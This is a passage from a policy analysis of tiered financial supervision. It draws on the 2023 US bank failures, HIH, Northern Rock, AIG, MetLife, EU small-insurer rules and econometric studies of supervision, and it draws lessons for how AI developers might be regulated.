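The Federal Reserve adds that SVB might have managed its size and foreign exposure to stay out of the stricter tier. This caveat matters because SVB was never big enough to face the full liquidity ratio on size alone. The old rules applied that ratio, and the requirement to count bond losses, to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB passed the $10 billion mark in the second quarter of 2020. If it had kept its foreign exposure at $9.9 billion, it could have avoided both requirements with the same bonds and depositors. Economists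 have since looked for similar behavior among banks with close to $100 billion in assets.

So the old rules would have covered SVB because of a proxy that had little to do with how it failed. This supports using several proxies, since one may identify a firm that another misses, but it also gives reason to doubt that a $50 billion threshold tracked risk better than a $100 billion one. A threshold based on uninsured deposits would have singled out SVB when it was a tenth of its final size.

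*Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve's summary of the Barr report, concludes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would likely have made the firm more resilient. The numbers support this cautious conclusion. The changes of 2018 and 2019 removed a warning that would have come about a year early, but it is unclear whether anyone would have acted on it.

### Signature and First Republic

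Signature Bank, in New York, had about $110 billion in assets and also relied heavily on uninsured deposits. Customers withdrew nearly a fifth of its deposits on the day SVB closed, and New York's regulator closed Signature two days later.

Two of the three failed banks, Signature and First Republic, had no holding company. Most of the enhanced standards apply to holding companies, so neither bank was subject to them, even though Signature had passed $100 billion in assets. This gap existed before the 2018 law, and repealing the 2019 rule would have changed little for either bank. An AI law that imposes duties only on a particular kind of company could leave the same gap.

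In its own review, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised Signature, mainly blamed the bank's management. It also admitted that it had too few examiners. An average of about 40% of the positions for supervising large banks in its New York office had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020, which delayed examinations and lowered their quality. Signature was therefore not getting the close attention that its tier called for. If an agency can't hire enough examiners, firms can get less oversight than their tier calls for, even when the law specifies how often to examine them.

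First Republic had about $213 billion in assets and made large mortgages at low interest rates to wealthy customers. Its mortgages lost value when rates rose, just as SVB's bonds had, and about two thirds of its deposits were uninsured. Still, it had no run until the other two banks failed. Customers then withdrew more than $100 billion in a few weeks. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion to support it, but regulators closed it on May 1 and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. The FDIC attributed the failure mainly to contagion and was unsure whether firmer supervision could have prevented it.

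First Republic is a real example of the joint failure assumed in the worked example. An examiner who scored the bank on its own might reasonably have called it sound in February 2023, but its risk depended partly on how many other banks had uninsured depositors and assets that had lost value.

### Emergency support for banks in a lighter tier

When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the solution that costs its insurance fund the least, and uninsured depositors usually bear some of the loss. Officials can set this rule aside only if they judge that following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. They did so for SVB and Signature on March 12, 2023, and protected every depositor in full. The Federal Reserve also began lending to other banks against Treasury and similar securities, which it valued at face value instead of market price, so that those banks would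 not have to sell them at a loss.

Congress had relaxed the standards for banks with less than $250 billion in assets because it considered them less dangerous to the financial system. Five years later, officials declared that the failure of a bank with $110 billion in assets posed a danger to that system. Barr wrote that SVB's collapse had consequences "not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework".

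A rescue doesn't prove that disaster would have followed without one. Officials had a weekend to decide, and they would have faced far more blame for a panic than for an unnecessary guarantee. That incentive also makes rescues likely. If the government will probably protect everyone when a mid-tier firm fails, regulators should account for that cost when they assign the firm's tier. The FDIC first estimated the losses to its fund at about $20 billion for SVB, $13 billion for First Republic and $2.5 billion for Signature.

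Officials may also have assigned the banks to the right tier given the information they had, since a single failure might have been harmless in calmer times. The harm a mid-tier firm can do depends on the condition of the firms around it and can change even when its assets hardly do, so a tier based only on the firm's size can't reflect these changes.

### Competing explanations

Barr argues that the rules were too weak and that supervisors had become too hesitant. His review reported that staff felt "a need to accumulate more evidence than in the past" before they issued findings or took enforcement action, which delayed them and sometimes led them to do nothing. The liquidity figures support his claim about the rules, at least regarding the absence of a warning. His claim about hesitation relies on what staff told colleagues after a public failure, when they had good reason to blame pressure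 from above.

The inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) covers supervision of the bank from January 2018 to its failure. Two senators who oppose Bowman's policies cite it as confirming that tailoring contributed to the failure. However, Davis Polk (2023), a law firm that advises banks, points out that the inspector general blamed factors such as a failure to fit supervision to SVB's most important risks, and did not count a less assertive supervisory culture among the root causes. If so, weakening banks' procedural protections in response would be a mistake. The GAO mainly criticized supervisors for being too slow to escalate, that is, to move from identifying a weakness to forcing the bank to fix it.

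Signature's failure is a useful test of Barr's view. The FDIC supervised the bank, so changes in the Federal Reserve's culture can't directly explain why its problems went uncorrected. The 2019 tailoring can't directly explain this either, because it changed standards that applied to holding companies. Weak rules may have contributed to SVB's failure, but they aren't enough to explain all three failures.

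*When Tailored Bank Supervision Becomes Structured Delay*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Pedro Batista, a banking law lecturer at the University of Leeds, focuses on timing. Batista accepts that regulators should not supervise a $30 billion bank like a global one, but he is concerned about the "hidden grace period" after a bank crosses a threshold. New standards phase in over several quarters, old ratings carry over, and supervisors can treat serious findings as problems to fix eventually. The bank is formally in a stricter tier, but supervisors still show it much of the tolerance of the old one. The delay also changes the bank's incentives, since managers can keep growing it and put off painful changes while they wait for the full rules.

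The dates at SVB closely fit this account. Fast growth is a warning sign, and a fixed transition period lets the fastest-growing firms grow the most before the rules apply. Batista wants regulators to shorten transitions, link signs of rapid growth or fragile funding to earlier action, and justify any waiver that prolongs the delay. He does not give a detailed design. The argument is even stronger for AI, because a developer could release several generations of models in three years, the time between SVB crossing the threshold and its first scheduled stress test.

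But a shorter transition would not have been enough. The full liquidity ratio and the requirement to count bond losses didn't apply in Category IV. SVB could therefore have complied with every Category IV rule on the day it crossed $100 billion and still shown a reassuring liquidity ratio. SVB also already had its risky combination of deposits and bonds when it was much smaller.

Rosengren and Comati argue that US supervisors react to losses when they should react to risks. SVB had been making the same bet for more than a decade, and it looked excellent as long as interest rates stayed low. The bank's shares returned 2,745% between 2009 and their peak in November 2021, compared with 319% for an index of bank shares. Examiners downgraded SVB only after rates had risen and the bet had gone wrong. By then, they could offer the bank little except a choice between keeping its losses hidden and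 revealing them.

They also checked whether other warning systems would have done better. Credit ratings and standard models that estimate how close a bank is to distress moved mainly after the losses, partly because the models use accounting figures that conceal the losses. SVB's share price changed earlier. After July 2020, it responded about twice as strongly to an index of technology shares as before, which suggests that the bank's fortunes had become more closely tied to its customers' industry. However, such a change is much harder for an examiner to recognize at the time than for researchers to find years later.

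Acting on risks is difficult because most of them do not turn into losses for a long time. An examiner who had ordered SVB to shorten its bonds in 2012 would have cost it years of profit before being proved right. Rosengren and Comati find that many of the banks with the highest shares of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022 were still near the top in 2025. They take this as a sign of lasting danger, but it also means that a bank can have a very high share for years without failing. They found no bank in 2025 with SVB's exposure on both sides of the balance sheet, so an examiner who looked for both exposures together would have raised far fewer false alarms than one who looked for either alone.

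Bowman, banking trade groups and Travis Hill, who has led the FDIC, blame examiners' preoccupation with process. Bowman made the same complaint to Congress in June 2026, and Rosengren and Comati also complain of a focus on process over risk. SVB's record gives this complaint some support, since examiners had written up dozens of findings but rated the bank's liquidity as strong when more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured.

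They draw a different lesson from it, however. They wanted more forceful examiners and thought stricter rules would have helped, whereas Bowman, as part of her remedy, has moved to cut the Federal Reserve's supervision staff by about 30%. The Board is also preparing to raise some of its thresholds. Evidence that examiners looked at the wrong things is a good reason to redirect them, but it doesn't show that there were too many of them. The unfilled examiner positions for Signature suggest that a shortage can also do harm.

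These explanations mostly concern different stages of the same failure. Rosengren and Comati explain why SVB could build up the risk, and Batista explains why moving to a higher tier had so little effect. Barr's counterfactual identifies a warning that the lighter tier lacked, and the complaint about process helps explain why examiners underrated the problems they saw. The evidence for delay is the strongest because it consists of undisputed dates. Claims about culture are the hardest to check because they depend on interviews and on officials' judgments of one another.

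### The Starling review

Bowman's new review is supposed to settle some of this. The Federal Reserve hired an outside firm, Starling, to conduct it. The Fed's announcement, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, describes the Barr report as the work of internal staff, done in a short time and with limited scope. Starling's co-founder Stephen Scott promised "facts, not politics" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

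Bowman presented the first findings in a speech in September 2026. She said that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022, but that a culture of risk aversion made them think it safer to do nothing than to act wrongly. She also said that the tailoring mandate did not cause the delays in supervision, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to report monthly on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. It did not release the full report with the speech. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first installment as an assessment of the three earlier government reviews.

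Bowman summarized a second interim review in testimony published on November 30. It found that supervisors had taken substantial action after all, but had not fixed the problems. The review attributed this to the division of authority between the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). Starling asked four people who had held or performed the role of vice chair for supervision what authority it carried. Three described it as an executive position, and one described authority as shared with the Reserve Banks. Such a disagreement could easily slow escalation for a bank in any tier.

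In June, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had asked Bowman to end the review, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). They saw a conflict of interest in hiring Starling to judge the consequences of Randal Quarles's policies, because Quarles had chaired a report that the firm published in April and had contributed to its other publications. Quarles had led the work on the tailoring rule as an earlier vice chair for supervision, and Bowman had voted for it.

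In July Warren sent another letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, asking the Federal Reserve's inspector general to investigate the contract. She cited press reports that Starling had struggled to speak to former officials, wanted an extension to January 2027 and had asked for help with legal costs if Congress questioned it. She has since demanded to know why some outside experts saw the report early, according to Law360's *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*. After the first findings, Appel (2026) argued in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* that the Board's own decisions had created the conditions for SVB's failure.

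These ties don't make the findings false, and Warren has a political interest in blaming the rule. But conclusions that readers can't check against the underlying documents deserve little weight, especially when they favor the official who commissioned them. Bowman pointed out that Quarles had left the post in October 2021, before SVB's problems became most apparent. This is a weak argument, because the rule stayed in force after he left and scheduled SVB's first stress test for 2024.

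Starling's finding about tailoring also explains only why examiners were slow to act in 2022. It could be correct without affecting the Barr report's liquidity figures, which concern what the rules required of the bank. Examiners can be at fault for ignoring what they knew even if the rules were also flawed in letting a bank with a full liquidity ratio of 82.6% count as compliant.

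## Reports on insurers and other firms that supervisors rated as low priority

SVB's tier depended mostly on its size. Other supervisors have relied more on judgment, scoring each firm on how likely it is to fail and how much harm its failure would do. Scoring can identify a dangerous firm that a size threshold would miss, but it helps only if supervisors score the firm accurately and act on the result.

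### HIH and the Australian scoring system

HIH was Australia's second largest insurer when it collapsed in March 2001 with debts of A$5.3 billion. Insurers collect premiums before they pay claims, sometimes many years before, so they have to set money aside for the claims they expect. HIH had not set aside enough. Its supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), was less than three years old. The government had formed APRA by merging several older regulators, according to *Australian Prudential Regulation Authority* (2005), a teaching case from ANZSOG, a school of government.

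Justice Neville Owen, who led the Royal Commission (a public inquiry) into the collapse, concluded that APRA did not cause it, as the Australian Treasury (2003) noted when his report came out. According to ANZSOG, the commission thought APRA could not have prevented the failure but criticized it for not recognizing how serious the situation was and responding too slowly.

APRA received many warnings about HIH. John Palmer, a Canadian regulator, listed them in a report for the commission, and WSWS (2003), a socialist news site, summarized his report. HIH's actuaries told APRA in 1999 that the company was insolvent. The Treasury and a senior HIH insider raised concerns in mid-2000. Two state insurance authorities wanted to send inspectors, but APRA asked them not to. When HIH missed a deadline for filing its quarterly figures, APRA gave it more time. Insurance Times reported that the commission's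 senior lawyer alleged APRA had missed at least 17 opportunities in two years, but this was not one of Owen's findings.

Around September 2000, APRA correctly assessed HIH as "high-risk" but apparently did nothing more about it, so HIH was treated like a low-priority firm. The written rules did not compel action either. According to AILA's *HIH* (2014), HIH's liquidator later called the old capital requirement simplistic and only weakly related to risk.

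In October 2002 APRA introduced two linked tools, one to score firms and one to decide how to respond. APRA's *Probability and Impact Rating System* (2018) explains the scoring. Supervisors mark a firm from 0 (best) to 4 (worst) in 12 categories, such as its board, its liquidity and its insurance risk. For most kinds of risk they give one mark for the danger in the business and another for the firm's controls, and average the two. They then weight each category by its importance to the firm. A separate rating covers the harm the firm's failure would do.

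An average risk score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose insurance risk makes up 30% of an insurer's score and gets the worst mark of 4, while every other category gets a 1. The total is 1.9, below the middle of the scale, even though badly underestimated claims can bankrupt an insurer by themselves. A supervisor can give insurance risk more weight, but only after recognizing how much it matters.

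The second tool, which APRA's *Supervisory Oversight and Response System* (2017) sets out, combines the probability and impact ratings to give each firm one of four stances:

| Stance | APRA's view of the firm | What APRA typically does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Able to meet its obligations in foreseeable conditions | Routine reviews and data analysis |
| Oversight | Sound for now, but vulnerable in extreme conditions | More frequent reviews, and persuasion |
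| Mandated Improvement | A potential danger to customers or the financial system | Demands a repair plan, and may raise capital requirements or limit growth |
| Restructure | About to fail, or an unacceptable risk | Replaces managers, merges the firm, withdraws its license or winds it down |

The third stance deals most directly with what went wrong at HIH. A firm in this stance must eventually fix its problems, move to Restructure or leave the industry, so APRA cannot rate a firm as dangerous and then leave it alone indefinitely. APRA also thinks its work is likely to make the most difference at this stage, which fits the principle of spending hours where they reduce harm the most.

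APRA tells each firm its rating but forbids the firm to publish it, in case a bad rating causes a panic. This secrecy makes sense for a bank that could suffer a run, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether APRA's actions match its ratings. An AI regulator would have less reason for secrecy, because AI developers have no depositors who could start a run.

Some responses were still slow after APRA introduced the tools. In August 2003 managers at NAB, a large Australian bank, still seemed to be delaying action after another APRA visit, according to ANZSOG. North and Wilson (2020) called APRA's responses to risky home lending between 2014 and 2018 "ad hoc, conservative, and reactive". Supervisors who score firms one at a time can miss a problem the firms share, although APRA kept its scores in a common database partly to spot such trends.

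APRA has since replaced both tools with the *Supervision Risk and Intensity (SRI) Model*, which puts each firm in one of four tiers and, separately, in one of five stages. The accounting firm Grant Thornton Australia (2020) explains that smaller firms, in the lower tiers, may get less routine supervision, but that any firm beyond the first stage can expect closer attention whatever its tier. APRA can therefore watch a small firm more closely if it is in trouble.

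### Northern Rock and the British risk scores

Tying action to a score does not help if the score is wrong. Northern Rock grew within a decade into Britain's fifth largest mortgage lender, funding its growth with short-term loans from other banks instead of customers' deposits, according to a US embassy cable published by Scoop as *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings* (2008). That funding dried up in August 2007. Northern Rock sought emergency help from the Bank of England, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalized the bank in February 2008.

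The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised Northern Rock using a scoring framework called ARROW. In early 2006 an FSA panel decided that the bank merited the lightest regime and lengthened the time between its major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Northern Rock was a high-impact firm, but the FSA gave more weight to the low estimate of its risk than to the damage its failure could do. The FSA's internal auditors later made recommendations to improve the supervision of high-impact firms, according to Insure Reinsure.

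The longer cycle cannot explain why the FSA missed the danger, because the panel met in February 2006 and even a two-year cycle would have put the next major review in February 2008, about five months after the run. The lack of contact between reviews mattered more. According to a commentary on the website of EMAG, a group of insurance policyholders, the FSA held only one set of its "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock between the panel's review and the start of the crisis. A long interval is safe only if fast growth or a change in funding can trigger an earlier review.

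The panel also had poor information. It saw other staff's conclusions about their meetings with the bank but no records of what had been said. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reported for the BBC that, because of such gaps, the FSA's auditors could not fully reconstruct what had happened before the 2006 review.

*FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) lists the main failings the auditors found. Supervisors had not followed up on how vulnerable the bank's business model was to changing markets, managers had not properly checked the supervisors' work, and the FSA had assigned too few resources to the bank. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that the supervision was not good enough but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

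In *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, the finance professor Varma warned that critics always have the benefit of hindsight and that the published summary might be a sanitized version of the audit. The warning about hindsight applies more to the criticism of the FSA's judgment than to the missing records, because keeping those records was standard practice at the time.

### AIG and the choice of supervisor

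American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, received more US government aid than any other company in the financial crisis. Much of the danger came from one unit, AIG Financial Products, which had sold credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a loan or bond defaults).

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised the entire AIG group because AIG also owned a small savings bank, or thrift, according to *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012) by the government watchdog SIGTARP. In testimony, the OTS (2010) put the thrift's assets at $1.1 billion. The OTS's *Targeted Review* (2007) describes AIG Financial Products as a $119 billion subsidiary, about a hundred times as large. AIG's supervisor was therefore determined by its ownership of a thrift, which had almost nothing to do with where the danger lay.

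Still, the OTS spent nearly three months in 2007 reviewing the unit's risk management. In March 2008, six months before the government rescue, it wrote that AIG's oversight of the unit "lacks critical elements of independence, transparency, and granularity", according to Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008). Scott Polakoff, the agency's acting director, later accepted some responsibility and admitted that his office had not fully assessed how vulnerable AIG's complex instruments were (Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight*).

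So the OTS examined the source of the danger but still underestimated it. An agency that mainly supervised savings banks may have lacked the expertise to judge swaps, but the case does not prove that another agency would have done better. It does give lawmakers a reason to choose a company's supervisor based on the company's most dangerous activity. An AI law that assigned each company to the regulator of its main business could leave a retailer's frontier model under an agency with expertise only in retail.

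### MetLife and tiers assigned one firm at a time

After the crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, place individual companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision if their distress could threaten the financial system. The council designated AIG in July 2013 and removed the designation in September 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017). It also designated MetLife, the largest US life insurer.

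MetLife sued in January 2015. It argued that the council had fixated on the company's size, relied on "unsupported guesswork" and applied standards meant for banks, Courthouse News reported. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded the designation in March 2016, in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). She ruled for MetLife on two counts in full and a third in part, and against it on the rest.

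Collyer objected mainly that the council had broken with its own guidance. It had not analyzed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016). It had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. Dechert, a law firm that represented supporters of MetLife, summarizes her reasoning in *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*. She reasoned that a council that ignores the costs cannot know whether a designation does more harm than good.

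Considering a firm's vulnerability is sensible in principle, but vulnerability is hard to estimate for a firm that has never been in trouble. A good-faith estimate for AIG in 2006 would probably have been low. If a regulator must show that distress is likely before it can supervise a firm closely, it may have to wait until the firm is already weak.

The government appealed but settled in January 2018, under a new administration, and MetLife stayed free of the designation (Wikipedia's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*). The appeals court never decided whether Collyer was right about costs, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is to designate firms in practice than of the legal limits.

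Designation can let an agency oversee a dangerous firm that falls below a fixed threshold. But the agency must defend its reasoning about that firm, possibly for years, against a company that can afford excellent lawyers. It therefore needs written criteria that it can follow and a careful record of its decisions. An agency with records as sparse as the FSA's on Northern Rock would struggle in court.

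### Europe's class of small and non-complex insurers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) will reverse the procedure by letting an insurer claim a place in a lighter tier, which it gets unless its supervisor objects. The directive amends Solvency II, the main EU law on insurers' finances, and applies from January 30, 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025).

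The new tier is for "small and non-complex" insurers. A non-life insurer, which covers things like cars and houses, must meet all of these criteria for two years in a row:

- It collects no more than €100 million in premiums a year.
- Its premiums from other EU countries are below €20 million or 10% of its total.
- Its claims and expenses have averaged less than its premiums over the past three years.
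- No more than 30% of its premiums come from certain lines, such as marine, aviation and credit insurance.
- No more than half of its premiums come from reinsurance, which means insuring other insurers.
- Its investment risk, as the law calculates it, is no more than 20% of its investments.
- It meets its capital requirement.

To qualify, life insurers must set aside no more than €1 billion for future claims and keep their exposure to interest rates within a cap. Some firms can never qualify, including those that calculate their capital requirement with their own models. Captives, which insure only their own corporate group, face easier conditions, and FERMA expects most EU captives to qualify (*Solvency II Review improves proportionality for captive (re)insurance companies*, 2024).

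Small size alone is therefore not enough. The European Commission's original proposal called these firms "low-risk profile undertakings" and gave supervisors one month to object, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)581* (2024). The final name is more accurate, since a small, simple insurer can still be badly run.

To join, an insurer sends its supervisor evidence that it meets the criteria and declares that it plans no strategic change within three years that would make it fail them. The supervisor has two months to object, or four during the first six months of the new system. It can object only if the insurer fails the criteria, does not meet its capital requirement without temporary relief, or has more than 5% of its home market. If the supervisor does nothing, the insurer joins automatically.

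Insurers classify themselves, and supervisors can do much of the checking with data that insurers already report in standard forms. Guidance from EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance authority, specifies which figures in those forms to use. But if an overworked supervisor doesn't reply to an insurer's notification, the insurer is approved by default, so the system depends on supervisors having enough staff to read the notifications.

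Insurers in the class may send a full narrative report every three years, or every five if the supervisor agrees. They can review their written policies every five years instead of annually, and one person can hold several control jobs. They must still meet their capital requirement, so the directive mostly simplifies paperwork and management without lowering financial protection.

Leaving the class takes longer than joining it. An insurer that stops meeting a criterion must tell its supervisor without delay, but it stays in the class until it has failed the criterion for two consecutive years, and leaves at the start of the third. Suppose a non-life insurer in the class collects €90 million in premiums in 2027 and grows by 50% a year. It passes the €100 million limit in 2028 and leaves the class in 2030, when its premiums reach about €300 million. A supervisor with serious concerns can withdraw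 individual concessions sooner, but it must justify this in writing. Under the directive, then, a supervisor has to notice that an insurer is growing fast and act on it, as US supervisors had to at SVB.

Insurers just outside the class can ask for the same concessions but need approval in advance. Insurance Europe, the industry's trade body, wants supervisors to grant identical treatment to insurers that narrowly miss the criteria, for example because their premiums are just over €100 million (*Increasing regulatory efficiency, enhancing proportionality and streamlining reporting requirements*). That would make the threshold less abrupt, but it would also raise the threshold in practice, and insurers just above the new one would have the same complaint.

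### Do small insurers cause most failures?

EIOPA keeps a database of insurers that failed or nearly did. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018) analyzes 180 cases from 31 countries between 1999 and 2016. By total assets, the cases divide as follows (leaving out two reinsurers):

| Type of insurer | Under €100 million | €100 million to €1 billion | Over €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
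| Non-life | 69 | 21 | 5 |
| Life | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| Both | 7 | 14 | 11 |

Most of the non-life insurers were small, but 56 of the 83 cases in the other two rows had assets of more than €100 million. The share of small firms also depends on how size is measured. About 81% of the non-life insurers had less than €100 million in premiums, and about 81% of the others had set aside less than €1 billion for future claims. These thresholds are almost exactly the size limits of the new class. Many of these insurers would have failed the class's other tests by the time they got into trouble, because they were losing money or short of capital. Regulators would learn more from knowing how many would have qualified three years earlier.

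Small insurers can account for most failures without having a higher failure rate than large ones, because most insurers are small. Suppose a country has 1,000 small insurers and 100 large ones, and 80 small and 20 large ones fail. Small insurers would account for 80% of the failures, but their failure rate would be 8%, compared with 20% for large insurers. EIOPA's case counts do not give failure rates by insurer size.

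The database also can't show how common failures are across Europe, because EIOPA first asked each national authority for its five most "economically significant" cases since 2000, whether the country had few insurers or hundreds. EIOPA left the authorities to interpret the phrase, but it probably favored large firms, which makes the number of small ones in the database more striking.

Of the 180 cases in EIOPA's database, 73 are near misses, which are valuable because post-mortems rarely examine firms that supervisors rescued. But EIOPA defines a near miss as a firm that would not have survived in its current form without the supervisor's intervention, and the supervisor makes that judgment. The database therefore cannot show whether supervision works, because every near miss counts as a success by definition and there is no comparison group of similar insurers that got less attention.

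It provides better evidence that insurers can fail together. About 37% of the life insurers' cases began in 2008 or 2009, compared with 15% of the non-life insurers'. Life insurers invest heavily in bonds and other securities, so a financial crisis hits many of them at once.

### Slow failures and fast ones

Most insurance customers cannot start a run. A driver with car insurance gets money only after an accident, and people who cash in a life policy early often pay a penalty. An insurer that is short of money can therefore keep operating for years, whereas the run on SVB took two days. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021), which expands the database to 219 cases, finds that the most common way to deal with a failed insurer is to stop it from selling new policies while it keeps paying claims on old ones. In the earlier data, cases lasted an average of 1.7 years from the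 supervisor's first measures to its last.

Supervisors can use that time to correct a mistaken tier assignment. But slow failures are easier to hide, as HIH shows, because an insurer can use new premiums to pay old claims. Customers still lost something in 30% of the cases in which authorities resolved a failed insurer. Insurance groups can also fail quickly if they take on other businesses. According to emptywheel's *Financial Services AIG Hearing Liveblog, Panel 1* (2009), Polakoff blamed AIG's rapid decline on cash shortages in its swaps and securities lending businesses.

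AI regulators should therefore choose between the two approaches according to how quickly harm could spread and whether anyone could stop it. An insurer's biased pricing model may do harm slowly and out of sight, much like HIH's missing reserves. Periodic checks can catch the bias if examiners look at the underlying records, and the insurer can then switch the model off. A model that can carry out cyberattacks could do serious damage within days, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. A rule that lets a developer stay in a lighter tier for two years after outgrowing it would be far too slow for such a model.

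## Statistical studies of whether closer supervision reduces risk

Post-mortems mostly concern firms that failed, so they can't show how often closer supervision keeps a firm out of trouble. Economists try to measure this by comparing large numbers of banks, but simply comparing closely supervised banks with others is misleading, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble.

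*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers more than 200,000 US bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. On average, examiners returned to a bank after 415 days and stayed for 31. In the last year before a bank failed, they returned after 177 days and stayed for 51. Because examiners spend more time at banks that are close to failing, a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that examinations cause failures. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which similar banks get different amounts of supervision for reasons unrelated to their risk.

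### When supervision changes by accident

In the most extreme case, the government moved the office that supervised several states' savings banks from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in the 1980s. Most of the supervisors quit instead of moving. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the department's 48 employees left, and the two remaining field agents had to cover almost 500 savings banks. In 1986 the national agency brought in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks.

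In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that these savings banks made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close them. Savings banks in other districts followed the same rules but did not take such risks. In an earlier version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche reported that the extra risk-taking stopped once the additional examiners arrived.

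Kandrac and Schlusche found none of these patterns at similar institutions with a different supervisor. This is evidence against the regional economy as the explanation, although the 1986 collapse in oil prices hurt Texas badly. The case is strong evidence that written rules are not enough, because the rules stayed the same while supervision almost disappeared. It is weaker evidence about cuts far smaller than Little Rock's, such as the Federal Reserve's plan to shed about 30% of its supervision staff.

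Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied a much smaller difference in supervision. They used the rule that lets small, healthy banks go 18 months between examinations instead of 12. From 1994 the size limit for most such banks was $250 million in assets, and around 2006 it rose to $500 million. A healthy bank just above the limit was therefore examined more often than a nearly identical bank just below it. Because the limit moved, Rezende and Wu could also remove the effect of anything else that changes at those sizes.

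Crossing the limit shortened the time between examinations by about 98 days. They estimated what a cut of 100 days does to a bank's results the following year:

| Measure | Average bank | Effect of 100 fewer days between examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans, as a share of all loans | about 1% | down 0.64 percentage points |
| Loans written off | about 0.4% | down 0.09 points |
| Money set aside for loan losses | about 0.4% | down 0.16 points |
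| Return on equity | about 12% | up 1.68 points |

The natural experiment found a much larger effect than a plain comparison of the same banks, which showed almost none. After three years, the effect on bad loans was still 0.43 points, but the effect on profits had faded.

The estimate for bad loans is surprisingly large. Moving from an examination every 520 days to one every 420 adds only one examination in six years, and it is hard to believe that this removes almost two thirds of a bank's bad loans. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Bill Emmons of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis also objected to the broad title of an early draft. In his view, the study does not support general conclusions about large US banks or other countries (Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*).

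Even so, the result conflicts with the research Black and Baldwin cited, which suggested that longer gaps between inspections make little or no difference. It is also a reason for caution about letting more banks go 18 months between inspections, as US agencies decided to do in September.

### Banks that are large for their district

The best evidence about mid-sized banks comes from comparing banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. The boundaries of the 12 districts have stayed the same since 1913, while some of the country's banking centers have grown and others have declined. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion would be among the most important in St. Louis but would attract much less notice in New York.

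Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used confidential records of examiners' time to show that roughly the five largest banks in each district got at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict. Using data from 1991 to 2014, they then matched each of these banks with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The very largest banks had no match, so the comparison covers only banks with less than $100 billion in assets.

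The top-ranked banks had about 25% fewer bad loans, and their earnings varied about 40% less. These differences appeared mainly in downturns, when failures do the most harm. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours are associated with 9% to 10% less volatile earnings, which makes a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The two groups had similar capital ratios and risk-weighted assets, so an official watching only those figures could not have told which group was safer.

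This design is less reliable than the other two. A bank that dominates its region may be safer for reasons other than supervision, such as loyal depositors. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits but concede that they can't rule this out. The average difference in bad loans was only weakly statistically significant, and too few of the banks failed for the researchers to study failure.

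The data on supervisory hours show that regional organization creates unofficial tiers, since a bank gets less attention if other banks in its region are much larger. This fits the finding by Eisenbach and colleagues that an hour of supervision is more effective in some districts than in others. Eisenbach and colleagues relied on a model of supervisors' choices, whereas Hirtle and colleagues compared actual outcomes, so the agreement between the two studies lends the findings some support.

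Cuadros-Solas, Chiarella and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberattacks, Banking Stability and the Value of Supervisory Strictness*, offer a weaker hint from the 2023 crisis. They found that shares in banks that had suffered cyberattacks before the crisis did better during it, and suggest that this was because supervisors had been stricter with those banks. The attacks could also have made managers more careful even without stricter supervision.

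### Stricter supervision can mean more failures

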